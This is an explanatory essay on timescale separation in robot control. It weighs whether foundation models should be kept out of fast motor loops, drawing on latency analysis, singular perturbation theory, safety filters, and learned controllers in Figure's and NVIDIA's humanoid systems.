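# Timescale separation as an argument for keeping foundation models out of low-level robot control

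## The argument and the control terms it uses

Most automatic machines use nested control loops. A slow outer loop sets the machine's targets, and faster inner loops move it to them. When an inner loop settles much faster than the outer loop changes its targets, a condition called timescale separation, engineers can design the two almost independently. Roboticists now apply this idea to robots that run on foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Such a model can take from tens of milliseconds to several seconds to respond, and its output for the same scene can vary from call to call. Many engineers conclude that a foundation model should set goals and motions, while small, simple controllers drive the motors and can override its commands. Other researchers would use learned networks in the fast loops as well, and some would abandon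 the nested structure altogether.

### A full cup and a knocked elbow

Suppose a robot arm is carrying an open cup of water to a table when a passer-by knocks its elbow. In *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) tested a similar case. They used a seven-joint Franka arm to move an 80-millimetre-wide cup along a looping path, triggered an emergency stop and filmed the water. With the cup filled to a depth of 60 millimetres, a controller that braked hard, with some smoothing, stopped the arm in 0.72 seconds and tilted the water's surface by 26.4 degrees. A controller that also predicted how the water would swing took 0.99 seconds and tilted the surface by 5.0 degrees, the limit they had set.

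Water in a cup swings much like a pendulum, at a pace that depends on the cup. For a round cup of radius $R$ filled to depth $h$, the natural frequency in radians per second is

$$\omega = \sqrt{\frac{g\,\xi}{R}\tanh\!\left(\frac{h\,\xi}{R}\right)}$$

where $g$ is gravity and $\xi$ is a constant of about 1.84. For this cup the formula gives about 21 radians per second, or 3.4 swings a second, and *Sloshing in coffee as a pumped pendulum* (2021) gives a range of 2.6 to 4.3 for common coffee cups. One swing therefore takes about 0.3 seconds. After a single sharp knock the surface reaches its steepest tilt a quarter of a swing later, so anything that is going to keep the water in the cup has roughly 75 milliseconds to act. A slow shove would leave more time.

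### From the instruction to the motor current

A vision-language-action model (VLA) directed the arm in the example. A VLA is a foundation model that takes camera images and an instruction ("put the cup on the table") and outputs robot actions. The survey *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026) explains that in nearly all such systems, an action is a target position, given as joint angles or a pose for the hand. The model outputs 5 to 50 of these targets a second, and a stack of fixed controllers turns each one into force.

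Every controller in that stack works by feedback. It measures some quantity, compares the measurement with a target, and sets its output so as to shrink the difference. The joint servo, which runs at up to 1,000 cycles a second, does this for the angle of a joint. *Hierarchical generative modelling for autonomous robots* (2023) gives a typical rule:

$$\tau^d = K_P\,(q^d - q) - K_D\,\dot{q}$$

Here $q^d$ is the target angle, $q$ the measured angle, $\dot{q}$ the joint speed and $\tau^d$ the target torque that the servo outputs. The stiffness $K_P$ acts like a spring that pulls the joint toward its target angle, and the damping $K_D$ acts like a shock absorber. A torque loop takes the target torque and sets a target for the motor current. The innermost loop then adjusts the voltage until the current matches. Some robots use a speed loop instead of a torque loop. *Tripody* (2026) describes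 a construction robot whose motor electronics run a speed loop at 5,000 cycles a second and a current loop at 15,000.

| Layer | What it sets | Typical rate | Time between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA (Zhang and Deng) | target positions | 5–50 per second | 20–200 ms |
| Joint servo (Zhang and Deng) | torque | up to 1,000 per second | 1 ms |
| Speed loop (*Tripody*) | target current | 5,000 per second | 0.2 ms |
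| Current loop (*Tripody*) | voltage | 15,000 per second | 0.07 ms |

Engineers call these fast loops low-level control. When the passer-by hits the elbow, the joint moves a degree or two off its target, and within about a millisecond the servo increases the commanded torque. The current loop adds little delay. *From Continuous Design to Delay-Aware Discrete Synthesis* (Pozo Fortunić, Yildirim and Haddadin, 2026) gives the minimum delay for such a digital loop as one and a half update periods: one for the computation, and half because the output stays constant until the next update. At 15,000 cycles a second, that is a tenth of a millisecond. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second may not deliver a new image before the arm starts pushing back.

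But the servo's formula does not account for the water. It restores the elbow's angle, and if the stiffness is high, it may do so with a second jolt. Zhang and Deng point out that a position servo cannot distinguish an obstacle from a contact that the task requires; its torque grows with the error until something yields or a limit trips. In the experiment at the start, a higher-level planner kept the water in the cup. It re-solved the stopping problem 20 times a second, looking two seconds ahead with a pendulum model of the water, and a 1,000-hertz loop carried out the result. The rival controller lacked only the pendulum model, and it spilled the water. Fast loops were necessary because the arm had to begin braking at once, but preventing the spill also required a model of the water, which the planner used only 20 times a second.

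### Why engineers stack loops by speed

A feedback loop is stable if the disturbances that enter it die away. Delay alone can make a loop unstable, even when the controller's rule is sensible. For example, a controller might steady the cup by pushing against each swing of the water. If its pushes arrive 150 milliseconds late, which is half a swing, the water is already travelling the other way. A push meant to oppose the motion then adds to it, so the swing grows and the water can spill.

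Nesting fast control loops inside slower ones keeps most of this trouble away from the slow layers. In *Development of a Novel Impedance-Controlled Quasi-Direct-Drive Robot Hand* (2023), the inner torque loop runs five times as fast as the loop that sets its targets. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025), a study of legged robots, finds that the motor loop acts as a nearly perfect source of torque at low to moderate speeds, as long as the learned policy's commands vary no faster than 25 hertz. The policy's designer can then ignore the motor's electrical behaviour. This requires hardware that can run the inner loop fast enough. Pozo Fortunić and colleagues calculate that, to keep its delay within two update periods, a current loop must update at least twelve times as fast as the quickest variation it has to follow.

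In *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024) treat the pattern as general and call it a layered control architecture. Their main example is the Apollo spacecraft's guidance, navigation and control system, in which guidance planned a path at a slow rate and control kept the craft stable along it at a high rate. They divide such systems into decision making, trajectory planning and feedback control, and observe that whatever the bottom layer computes while running usually has to be "simple, fast, and rigid". An engineer who accepts this constraint can still put a slow, complicated component at the top, including a foundation model, provided that a fast one runs beneath it.

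### Fifty commands a second, half a second late

Descriptions of robot models often give only one number for speed, and it is often the wrong one for this argument. The control rate is the number of commands per second that a layer sends to the layer below. Latency is the time from an observation to the first action computed from it. The control rate can be high even when latency is long, because most VLAs output a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, in a single call, and the robot executes that chunk while the model computes the next one.

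Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, worked out what follows for reaction time, the interval from a sudden event to the robot's response. If the event falls just before the model takes in a new observation, the robot responds after one latency. If it falls just after, the event has to wait for the next observation, and the response comes later by the whole interval between calls. Events occur at random moments, so with calls that overlap the motion the average is

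$$\text{mean reaction time} = \text{latency} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{time spent executing each chunk})$$

If a model has a latency of 250 milliseconds and its robot executes 25 actions from each chunk at 50 a second, the motors receive a new target every 20 milliseconds. But the robot's response to a knock, beyond what the servo does by itself, still comes 250 to 750 milliseconds afterwards, with an average of 500. If the robot instead halts at the end of each chunk to wait for the next, the average rises to 625 milliseconds, by which time the water in the cup has swung back and forth twice.

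*REACT* (2026) reports a test of this effect on hardware. A Franka arm controlled by π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, had to click a mouse when a signal on a screen turned green. With the same trained model, the arm took 1,505 milliseconds on average when it executed 50 actions per call and 768 when it executed 10. At about 30 actions a second, the formula predicts a gap of about 670 milliseconds between the two settings, and the measured gap was 737. A person operating the arm remotely needed 705 milliseconds, so much of the total time comes from sources other than the model, presumably mainly the arm's own movement. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a simulation benchmark, describes the same split as two clocks, with a command sent every 50 milliseconds and new visual information arriving less often.

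Latency also includes camera delays and the lag between command and motion. In the set-up that *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) measured, these delays brought the total to roughly 127 milliseconds, of which the model's computation took about 62.

The last timing term is jitter, the variation in latency from one call to the next. A designer can allow for a delay that is always 20 milliseconds far more easily than for one that is usually 2 and occasionally 20. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that run on a robot's own computer, cites jitter spikes of 5 to 20 milliseconds on common embedded boards. In a loop of 500 cycles a second, the longest of those spikes would last ten updates. These spikes occur because the operating system shares the processor among many programs, so a small controller on the same board would have them too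 unless it had its own real-time system. Large models are therefore only partly responsible for irregular timing.

### Five premises and two conclusions

With these terms the argument for keeping foundation models out of low-level control runs as follows.

1. Some physical events call for a corrective response within a short time.
2. Large models respond later than that, and at irregular intervals.
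3. The outputs of large models vary from call to call, and nobody can prove that they will stay within safe bounds.
4. Small controllers can respond in time, and regularly.
5. For some small controllers, engineers can prove a stated property, such as never leaving a safe region, under stated assumptions.

The word "some" in the first premise matters because an arm carrying a closed bottle faces no 75-millisecond limit. The second premise may stop being true as models get faster. *FlashVLA* (2026) cut a call to a π0.5-type model to 20.3 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, which allows about 50 fresh decisions a second. The third premise combines unpredictable output with difficulty of proof, which are separate problems. Many VLAs build each action chunk from random noise, and an engineer could fix the noise so that the same image always led to the same motion, but that would not make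 the model easier to prove safe. According to Grover and colleagues, size and opacity are the main obstacles to proof, since formal methods give strong guarantees for small or structured networks but do not scale to large ones that take in several kinds of input.

People draw two conclusions from this list and often state them together. The first, the rate claim, is that a large model should not run the fastest loop. It depends on the premises that the loop has a deadline, that large models miss it and that small models meet it (premises 1, 2 and 4). It would hold even for a large model proven perfectly safe, as long as that model remained slow.

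The authority claim is that a fast, verified controller should have final authority over a large model, meaning it can change or refuse any command before it reaches the motors. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the underlying idea as a separation of capability from assurance: a high-performance controller acts while a monitor certifies that conditions are safe, and a simpler, well-understood controller takes over when they are not. The claim rests on premises 3 and 5, that proof is lacking for large models and available for small ones. It also requires the verified controller to respond promptly, because a veto has no effect on a command that has already reached the motors. A model that reliably responded every millisecond would refute the rate claim but not the authority claim.

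The authority claim also assumes that the fast controller can recognise a dangerous command, though its supporters do not always state this. A filter that checks only joint limits and collisions would allow a motion that passes both checks but empties a cup over someone's lap.

Real designs show that one of the two claims can hold without the other. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) pairs a large controller with a small neural network that reads a few dedicated safety sensors and issues the final action. The paper applies formal verification only to the small network. That network is trusted with the final action because it is small and verified, even though it is also learned.

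### Three positions

Supporters of a verified fast layer accept both claims and want a controller with proved properties between every large model and the motors. A second group accepts the rate claim but would train all the layers, with a small network reacting quickly beneath a slow model that interprets the scene. *Leap-VLA* has this design, with a slow backbone and a fast action head, and *NeuroVLA* (2026) makes a related case for local feedback pathways that bypass the large model. A third group wants one network to run from camera to motor command, with no hand-designed layer in between.

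Almost nobody holds the third position in its pure form today. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes policies that output low-level actions directly, such as joint torques, from systems in which a model picks a goal and a classical planner works out the movement. But the typical VLA outputs positions, and Zhang and Deng count only a few policies that command torque, mostly for walking. No one is proposing that a billion-parameter network set motor voltages 15,000 times a second either, so the current dispute about rate concerns the range between about 50 and 1,000 cycles a second, where the joint servo now works.

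Here the three camps disagree about matters of fact, including how many useful tasks have deadlines that a large model will keep missing as hardware improves, and whether a well-planned chunk of actions can replace fast feedback. The importance of latency is also in doubt. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, found that on tasks with moving objects, lower latency alone did not help, and methods that joined successive chunks smoothly did better. On authority, the camps disagree about how much a proof covers once the robot leaves the conditions assumed in the proof, and how much skill is lost when a simple controller that has no information about the task can overrule a model that does.

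## The case for giving a fast, verified controller final authority

Aircraft, walking robots and power grids already run on control loops stacked by speed, so supporters of a verified fast layer have a long engineering record to cite. They can also cite theorems about what a fast lower layer guarantees when the layer above it is slow, complicated or wrong. The older theorems bear mostly on the rate claim. Work from 2025 and 2026 adds safety guarantees, and one 2026 result bears directly on the authority claim because its guarantee holds whatever the upper layer commands.

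### Three layers from one problem

Matni and colleagues start from the single problem of finding a rule that turns a robot's current state into a motor command. The resulting motion must complete a task stated in formal logic, obey the robot's physics and never leave a set of safe states. This problem is usually too hard to solve directly. The task involves discrete choices, such as which place to visit first, while the motors need a continuous stream of commands.

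Their method is to copy a variable, require the copy to agree with the original, and then drop the requirement. They first divide the robot's space into cells and add a coarse copy of the state that records only the current cell. Once the coarse copy no longer has to match the real robot at every instant, choosing a sequence of cells becomes a separate puzzle, and this is the decision-making layer. They then add a second copy, a reference trajectory $r$ that runs through the chosen cells. If the robot need not follow $r$ exactly, finding $r$ is a path-planning problem, which gives the middle layer. The feedback layer has to keep the real state $x$ close to $r$:

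$$\min_{u_{fb}} \int \left(\|x-r\|_Q^2+\|u_{fb}\|_R^2\right)dt \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot x=f(x,\,u_{ff}+u_{fb})$$

Here $u_{ff}$ is the planner's suggested command and $u_{fb}$ is the feedback layer's correction. The weights $Q$ and $R$ set how much error counts relative to effort. Each agreement that the derivation drops becomes an error that a lower layer must keep small.

In Matni and colleagues' running example, a wheeled robot in a square two units wide must visit a small circle in the middle and then the upper right corner. The decision layer picks moves on a grid of 196 cells. The planner draws a path through those cells using a simplified model that ignores which way the robot is facing. The feedback layer then steers the actual robot along the path. Matni and colleagues assume the robot can stay within 0.05 units of the path, so the planner leaves that much clearance.

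The layers in Apollo-style guidance exchange the same kinds of information. Guidance sends a reference path down to control, control sends the tracking error back up, and navigation gives both an estimate of the craft's position and speed.

The bottom layer can be simple because it acts only on the error and needs no model of the robot. Each motor controller can run its own copy of the rule more than 1,000 times a second. For an arm with a motor at every joint, Matni and colleagues add a term that cancels gravity and then track an energy-like quantity $V$, where $e$ is the error in the joint angles and $D$ describes the arm's inertia:

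$$V=\tfrac12\,\dot e^{\top} D\,\dot e+\tfrac12\,e^{\top}K_P\,e, \qquad \dot V\le-\dot e^{\top}K_D\,\dot e\le 0$$

The first term is the kinetic energy of the error, and the second is the energy stored in the servo's virtual springs. The damping $K_D$ can only remove this energy, so the arm settles at its target. "Verified", in the claim that such a controller should have final authority, refers to this kind of proof. The proof takes a few lines because the controller has little more than two gains per joint.

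Matni and colleagues call layering "the best (and arguably only) way" to implement robot controllers in practice, basing this judgement on experience. They acknowledge that their derivation leaves out disturbances and modelling errors, and that the basic tracking problem has no bound on the error. They also have no method for deciding how many layers a machine should have, and they leave learning for later work. *Layered Control Architectures*, Csomay-Shanklin's 2025 thesis, supervised by Ames, fills some of these gaps for legged robots. Its low-level layers keep the robot inside a "tracking tube" around the planned motion, so the planner above can use a much coarser description of the robot.

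### The mathematics of fast and slow motion

The derivation explains what each layer does, but it does not establish that the layers will work together once a designer has built them separately. For that, control theorists use singular perturbation theory. Kokotovic (1983), in *Applications Of Singular Perturbation Techniques to Control Problems*, surveys the theory and traces it back to work on fluid flow in 1904. Leaving out external inputs, the standard model has a slow state $x$ and a fast state $z$:

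$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f(x,z), \qquad \varepsilon\,\frac{dz}{dt}=g(x,z)$$

Because $\varepsilon$ is small, $dz/dt=g/\varepsilon$ is large whenever $g$ is not close to zero, so $z$ changes quickly. In the limit $\varepsilon=0$, the second equation becomes $0=g(x,z)$, which we solve for $z$ as a function of $x$, written $z=\varphi(x)$. This is the quasi-steady state, the value at which the fast part $z$ settles while the slow part $x$ has barely moved. Substituting it into the first equation gives a smaller model in $x$ alone, $dx/dt=f(x,\varphi(x))$.

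In an electric motor, for example, the speed changes slowly and the current changes quickly, and the inductance of the windings plays the role of $\varepsilon$. If an engineer neglects the inductance, the voltage and speed determine the current immediately, and only one differential equation, for the speed, remains. According to Kokotovic, engineers were simplifying models this way long before anyone told them it was a singular perturbation.

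Tikhonov's theorem gives conditions under which the simplification is sound. With $x$ held fixed and $z$ evolving on the fast time scale $\tau=t/\varepsilon$, the quasi-steady state must be a stable equilibrium, and $z$ must start close enough to converge to it. At every point along the motion, the eigenvalues of $\partial g/\partial z$ must also have real parts below some fixed negative number, so that small deviations in $z$ die away at a guaranteed rate. If these conditions hold, then for small enough $\varepsilon$ the true $x$ stays close to the simplified one, and $z$ does the same after a brief initial transient. Megretski (2003), in *Singular Perturbations and Averaging*, bounds the error in $x$ by a constant times $\varepsilon$, so making the inner loop twice as fast halves the bound.

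The theorem holds over a finite time interval. For a machine that has to run indefinitely, Kokotovic also shows that if the simplified slow model is stable too, the whole system is stable for every $\varepsilon$ below some threshold. In a robot, the servo and the arm it moves are the fast part, and the planner or large model closes the slow loop. The theorem lets the designer of the slow loop proceed as if the arm went where it was told.

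### A worked example

Suppose an outer loop has to bring a robot's hand to a mark. It measures the distance $x$ from the mark and asks for a velocity of $-kx$, so the gain $k$ sets how hard it corrects. The inner loop produces the actual velocity $z$, which approaches the requested value with time constant $T$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=z, \qquad T\,\frac{dz}{dt}=-kx-z$$

With a perfect inner loop ($T=0$) the distance would shrink smoothly at the rate $k$. For any real $T$ the two equations combine into $T\ddot x+\dot x+kx=0$, which is the equation of a damped spring. Its damping ratio is

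$$\zeta=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{kT}}$$

The hand comes to rest without passing the mark when the ratio is 1 or more, but overshoots and swings back when the ratio is below 1. The table shows what happens when the hand starts from rest with an outer gain of 4 per second, or a correction time of about a quarter of a second.

| Inner time constant $T$ | $kT$ | Damping ratio | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 ms | 0.1 | 1.58 | none |
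| 62.5 ms | 0.25 | 1.00 | none |
| 250 ms | 1 | 0.50 | 16% |
| 1,000 ms | 4 | 0.25 | 44% |

In the first row, the inner loop is ten times as fast as the outer one, and the simplified model predicts that the error decays at 4 per second, close to the exact figure of 4.5. When the two loops run at the same speed, the hand overshoots by 16 per cent, although the simplified model predicts no overshoot.

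By the same formula, if a large model ran the inner loop with a time constant of 250 milliseconds, a designer would have to cut the outer gain to 0.4 per second to keep $kT$ at 0.1. The hand would then need about 2.5 seconds to correct most of an error. The system still remains stable however large $T$ is. A lag like this, where the response starts at once and builds up, is less destabilizing than a pure delay.

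### What Tikhonov's conditions leave open

Tikhonov's theorem requires the inner loop to be fast and stable, but it does not restrict where the function $g$ comes from. A trained network that responds smoothly and settles quickly would satisfy it as well as a servo with two hand-tuned gains. The theorem therefore supports the rate claim but does not favour hand-written controllers over learned ones. However, proving that the conditions hold is far easier for a servo than for a large network.

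A fast, stable inner loop does not guarantee that the whole machine behaves well. Kokotovic gives an example in which the fast variable has three resting values, two of them stable, and the theorem accurately describes the system whichever stable value it settles at. If the fast variable starts below 2, it settles at one value and the slow variable dies away, but if it starts above 2, it settles just as quickly at the other and the slow variable grows to infinity in finite time.

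The designer also has to work out what counts as "small enough" for each machine. In another of Kokotovic's examples, an $\varepsilon$ below 0.01 guarantees recovery when the fast variable starts up to 10 units from zero, and an $\varepsilon$ below 0.005 extends this to 20. A faster inner loop can thus recover from a larger upset.

Control loops can also work well together at similar speeds. Berberich (2026), in *A Robust Control Architecture for Multirate Systems and their Interconnections*, derives stability tests for linear systems whose controllers update on separate clocks. The tests allow the clocks to be unsynchronised and irregular, with similar or very different rates, as long as the time between updates stays within known limits. A designer can use them to slow one controller down and speed another up while keeping the same robustness. The method needs linear equations for every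 part of the loop, and nobody has those for a VLA, although the tolerance for irregular updates would suit a large model with jitter. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of clocks, but Berberich reduces this by analysing subsystems separately.

*A Lyapunov-Based Small-Gain Theorem for Fixed-Time ISS* (2025) reaches a similar result for algorithms that steer a running plant toward its best operating point. Designers normally make such algorithms much slower than the plant, but standard theory can require a far larger gap in speed than necessary. For suitable cost functions, the paper proves good tracking without any gap. Timescale separation is therefore sufficient but not necessary for stability, so a designer who gives it up loses a simple proof but may still have a stable robot.

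### From stability to safety

Stability is not enough for the authority claim, because an arm can settle exactly on its target after passing through the space where someone is standing. Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Safe Control of Feedback-Interconnected Systems via Singular Perturbations*, extend the theory of fast and slow parts to safety. They describe the safe region by a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside it and zero at its edge. A controller keeps the machine inside if it limits how quickly $h$ can fall, and the limit tightens as the edge approaches:

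$$\nabla h(x)^{\top} f \;\ge\; -\alpha(h(x))+\eta$$

The function $\alpha$ shrinks to zero at the edge of the safe region, and $\eta$ is a margin for error. The designer checks this condition only on the simplified slow model. Di Gregorio and colleagues prove that the guarantee carries over to the full machine if the fast part is exponentially stable and $\varepsilon$ is below a threshold. The guarantee applies as long as $h(x)$ is at least as large as a measure of how far the fast state is from its quasi-steady value, so a machine near the edge can tolerate very little of this deviation. The threshold rises with $\eta$, so a designer can compensate for a slower inner loop by keeping the machine further from obstacles.

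The test was a simulation of a two-joint arm that had to swing through 180 degrees among five round obstacles. The safety filter, a layer that changes a proposed command only as far as safety requires, ignored the motor currents. The simulation covered ten inductance values, from 0.001 to 0.035. At low values the arm respected every limit, but above a critical value it broke them, even though the filter's calculation was the same throughout.

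In a second test, the fast part was the filter's own software. Many filters find the nearest safe command by solving a small optimisation problem. In this test, the solver worked towards the answer step by step while the machine kept moving. A filter that solved the problem exactly at every instant kept the system safe, but the step-by-step version did so only when it ran fast enough. A verified rule can therefore still fail if the computer runs it too slowly.

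These results treat both parts as changing continuously, whereas a large model typically sends a target and then nothing for 20 to 200 milliseconds. Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems*, deal with this case for linear machines whose motors have limits. A slow planner works with a simple model, and a fast tracking controller makes the real machine follow it. They start from a failure in which the planned path is safe but the robot cuts into a forbidden area, because its motors cannot follow the path exactly. Their remedy is to calculate how far the robot can stray. In typical cases the bound is

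$$\text{largest tracking error}=\gamma\times\text{largest command the planner may issue}$$

where $\gamma$ depends on the machine and the tracking controller. The planner then treats every wall as if it were thicker by roughly that amount. A planner with permission to issue large commands has to keep a wider clearance. In a simulated maze the method avoided the collisions, and running the tracking controller faster made the robot follow more closely.

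This result has two limitations that matter for large models. It guarantees a safe position only when the planner updates, although the limits on motor commands hold at every fast step. It also works with any planner that respects the tightened limits, but a VLA is not guaranteed to respect them. If a VLA replaces the planner, another component has to enforce those limits.

### A guarantee that holds whatever the planner commands

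*Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (Takayama, Iovine and colleagues, 2026) supplies a component of this kind, and its result is perhaps the clearest theoretical support for giving that component final authority. Each layer has a contract stating what it guarantees and what it assumes about the other. The lower layer ensures safety (something bad never happens) by itself, whatever the planner commands. Liveness (something good eventually happens) requires both layers, because the planner must choose sensible targets and the lower layer must follow them.

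The device that makes this work is a reference governor, which sits between the planner and the tracking controller. The planner asks for a target $r$, and the governor passes on a filtered target $v$ that moves toward $r$ at a speed set by the remaining safety margin:

$$\dot v=\kappa\,\max\bigl(0,\;\Gamma(v)-V(e)\bigr)\,\rho(r,v)$$

In this rule, $V(e)$ measures the current tracking error, $\Gamma(v)$ is the largest error that still keeps the machine within its limits, and $\rho$ points toward the planner's target and away from the limits. The constant $\kappa$ sets the overall speed. When the margin reaches zero, the filtered target stops until the machine catches up and the margin grows again. If the planner's target is dangerous, the filtered target stops short of the danger. If the planner fails to produce a new target, it repeats its last one, and the machine stays safe but may get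 no closer to its goal.

Takayama and colleagues prefer a governor that acts on the target to a filter on the motor commands. Such a filter changes how the machine responds to its targets, and the planner's predictions depend on that response. The governor leaves the inner loop unchanged, so the loop's proofs still hold, and an engineer could add the governor above an existing servo.

The proof that the machine reaches its goal requires the planner's period to be at least as long as the lower layer takes to settle. If a servo needs 100 milliseconds to settle, a model that sends it a new target every 20 milliseconds fails this condition, and one that sends a target every 200 milliseconds meets it. A slow upper layer is therefore not a defect in this scheme, although slowness is the usual complaint about large models. The case study accompanying the proof showed that the condition is stricter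 than necessary.

The safety guarantee requires that the designer know how the tracking error evolves, that disturbances stay below a stated size, and that the limits be expressible as linear inequalities on the machine's state. Takayama and colleagues tested the scheme on a simulated battery and supercapacitor, a much simpler system than a robot arm that handles objects.

The layer with final authority can also run more slowly than the fastest loop. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) describes a construction machine whose low-level controller runs 100 times a second and whose safety filter runs four times a second. The filter takes the planned path and calculates the speed and steering closest to it that keep the loader safe, and the low-level controller carries out each command for 25 steps. If the loader falls too far behind the plan,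 the plan pauses until it catches up. The speed required of the layer with final authority depends on how quickly the danger can develop, and a quarter of a second would be too slow to keep the water in a knocked cup from spilling.

### What a builder of large models recommends

A company that builds VLAs also supports dividing the work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a model card published on 30 July, describes a VLA that runs on the robot's own computer. It recommends a "layered approach to safety". A separate reasoning model should judge whether an action makes sense and is safe in its context. Low-level controllers should handle collision-free motion planning, balance and force control. The robot should also have functional safety mechanisms designed for its hardware (emergency-stop circuits are one example of such mechanisms).

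The advice is somewhat credible because a developer has little to gain from understating what its model can do alone. Google DeepMind evaluated the model mainly on stationary two-armed robots, and its model card treats the risks of mobile robots and whole-body control as out of scope. The card also describes a single model for several types of robot, and such a model cannot contain each robot's safety hardware.

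The card presents the division as a matter of safety and gives no timing figures, so the division would apply equally to a much faster model. It does not require the low-level controllers to be verified or written by hand, and a learned balance controller would fit its wording. The hardware mechanisms come closest to full final authority, since an emergency-stop circuit can cut power to the motors whatever the software commands.

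## The case for fast layers that are themselves learned

Google DeepMind's model card allows for a learned balance controller, and other companies already run such controllers on humanoid robots. The engineers who build them agree that the bottom layer must run faster than the layers above it, but they don't require it to be hand-written or proved safe. Tikhonov's theorem permits a trained inner loop, but their main reason for using one is practical. Lifting a plate shifts a humanoid's balance, and taking a step changes its reach, so rules written separately for arms and legs keep interfering with each other.

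### Figure's three systems

The clearest example comes from Figure, which makes humanoid robots. Its 2025 write-up, *Helix*, describes a two-part VLA that controls a robot's upper body. System 2 is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. Seven to nine times a second, it takes in a camera image, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and an instruction, and condenses them into one list of numbers. System 1 is a network with 80 million parameters that takes in the same kinds of image and position data, plus System 2's latest list. It outputs targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second, or 22 to 29 times for each update from System 2.

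The two networks run on separate graphics processors. System 2 writes its list into shared memory whenever it finishes, and System 1 reads whatever is there, so System 1 always works from slightly old instructions. Figure trained the two networks together with the same delay, which let System 1 learn to handle it.

At a control rate of 200 a second, commands are 5 milliseconds apart, but the robot takes longer than that to react. Figure's *Scaling Helix*, which covers a later version for handling parcels, describes the output as action chunks. Figure gave that version a short history of the robot's positions so that it could replan more often without losing continuity, and the robot then corrected sooner when a package shifted.

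In January 2026 Figure extended the model to the whole body and added a third layer, System 0. The sizes of Systems 1 and 2 and System 2's rate in the table come from the earlier write-up, and the rest comes from Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*.

| Layer | Parameters | Main inputs | Output | Updates per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | 7 billion | camera images, instruction | list of numbers encoding the goal | 7–9 |
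| System 1 | 80 million | head and palm cameras, fingertip touch, joint positions, System 2's list | target for every joint | 200 |
| System 0 | 10 million | joint state, motion of the body, System 1's targets | commands to the joint actuators | 1,000 |

The sizes largely explain the rates. A network has to read all its weights from memory at least once to produce an output. At two bytes each, 7 billion weights fill 14 gigabytes, so running System 2 at 1,000 cycles a second would mean moving 14 terabytes a second. A computer small enough to fit inside a robot typically moves a few hundred gigabytes a second, enough to run System 2 about 20 times a second. System 0 needs only 20 gigabytes a second at its full rate. Figure also calls System 0 a foundation model, but it is 700 times smaller than System 2, and the rate claim is no reason to keep a network of that size out of the fast loop.

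System 0 has no camera. If someone knocks the elbow of a robot carrying a full cup of water, System 0 can start correcting the posture within a few milliseconds, but it has no more information about the water than a joint servo does. System 1, which receives images of the cup, has to steady the water.

Figure trained System 0 on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, converted to the joints of its robot. The network learned to reproduce these movements in simulation through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to make high-scoring actions more likely. Figure ran more than 200,000 simulated environments in parallel and varied the physics between them. This technique, called domain randomization, keeps a network from depending on one exact value of, say, friction or weight. The trained network then worked directly on real robots. Training it to follow human motion replaced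 separate scoring rules for walking, turning, crouching and reaching.

According to Figure, System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. Traditional designs use one controller for walking and another for handling objects, with a program that switches between them, so the robot walks, stops, steadies itself, reaches, grasps and walks again. With Helix 02, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a continuous four-minute run of 61 actions, closing a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure gave no error rate and did not say how many attempts the film took. The announcement also does not compare the old code with the new network on the same task, so the line count cannot be used to judge how much the robot improved.

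### NVIDIA's version keeps the servo

The first of NVIDIA's GR00T models for humanoids, *GR00T N1* (2025), pairs a vision-language module, System 2, with a network that generates motions, System 1. NVIDIA trained the two jointly, as Figure did. Later versions improved the large model; *HWAM* (2026) lists a newer vision-language backbone among the changes that led to version N1.7. In the experiments of *OpenHLM* (2026), version N1.6 sends commands to a separate low-level controller that handles balance and locomotion. The same team also retrained a second large model, Ψ₀, on that controller's commands and ran it with that controller instead of the one it was built for.

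*DiffGR00T* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines N1.7 with *SONIC* (2025), a whole-body controller that NVIDIA trained on motion-capture recordings. NVIDIA's partners have released much of that data, 142,220 sequences from 522 actors. N1.7 outputs 40 "motion tokens" per call, each a list of 64 numbers that encodes a whole-body movement, and the robot uses the first 20 before switching to the next call's tokens. Fifty times a second, SONIC combines the current token with the last ten readings of the robot's joints and orientation, and outputs target angles for 29 joints. Ordinary joint servos then turn the angles into torque.

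In this design, the large model sets 0.4 seconds of motion at a time, while SONIC, NVIDIA's learned layer, corrects the robot's balance every 20 milliseconds. SONIC took over only the control between the large model and the servo, whereas Figure's learned layer runs at the same rate as the servo.

In this division of work, the large model learns from demonstrations which tokens to generate, but that training doesn't account for whether the robot stumbled while carrying them out. Wu and colleagues tried to fix this. Because SONIC is a neural network, they could calculate how a small change in a token would change the joint commands. They trained another network to predict the robot's next state from those commands, which extended the calculation to the resulting motion. They then worked backwards from errors in the motion to adjust the part of N1.7 that generates tokens, leaving SONIC unchanged.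 Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 59.2 to 71.7 per cent.

This kind of training would be very hard with 109,504 lines of C++ full of switches between modes, although it would work with a simple servo formula. Allowing such training is an advantage of learned layers, but so far it has been shown only in simulation. It is not evidence that learned controllers balance better than hand-written ones, because SONIC was the same before and after the training.

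### Earlier controllers for legs, drones and plasma

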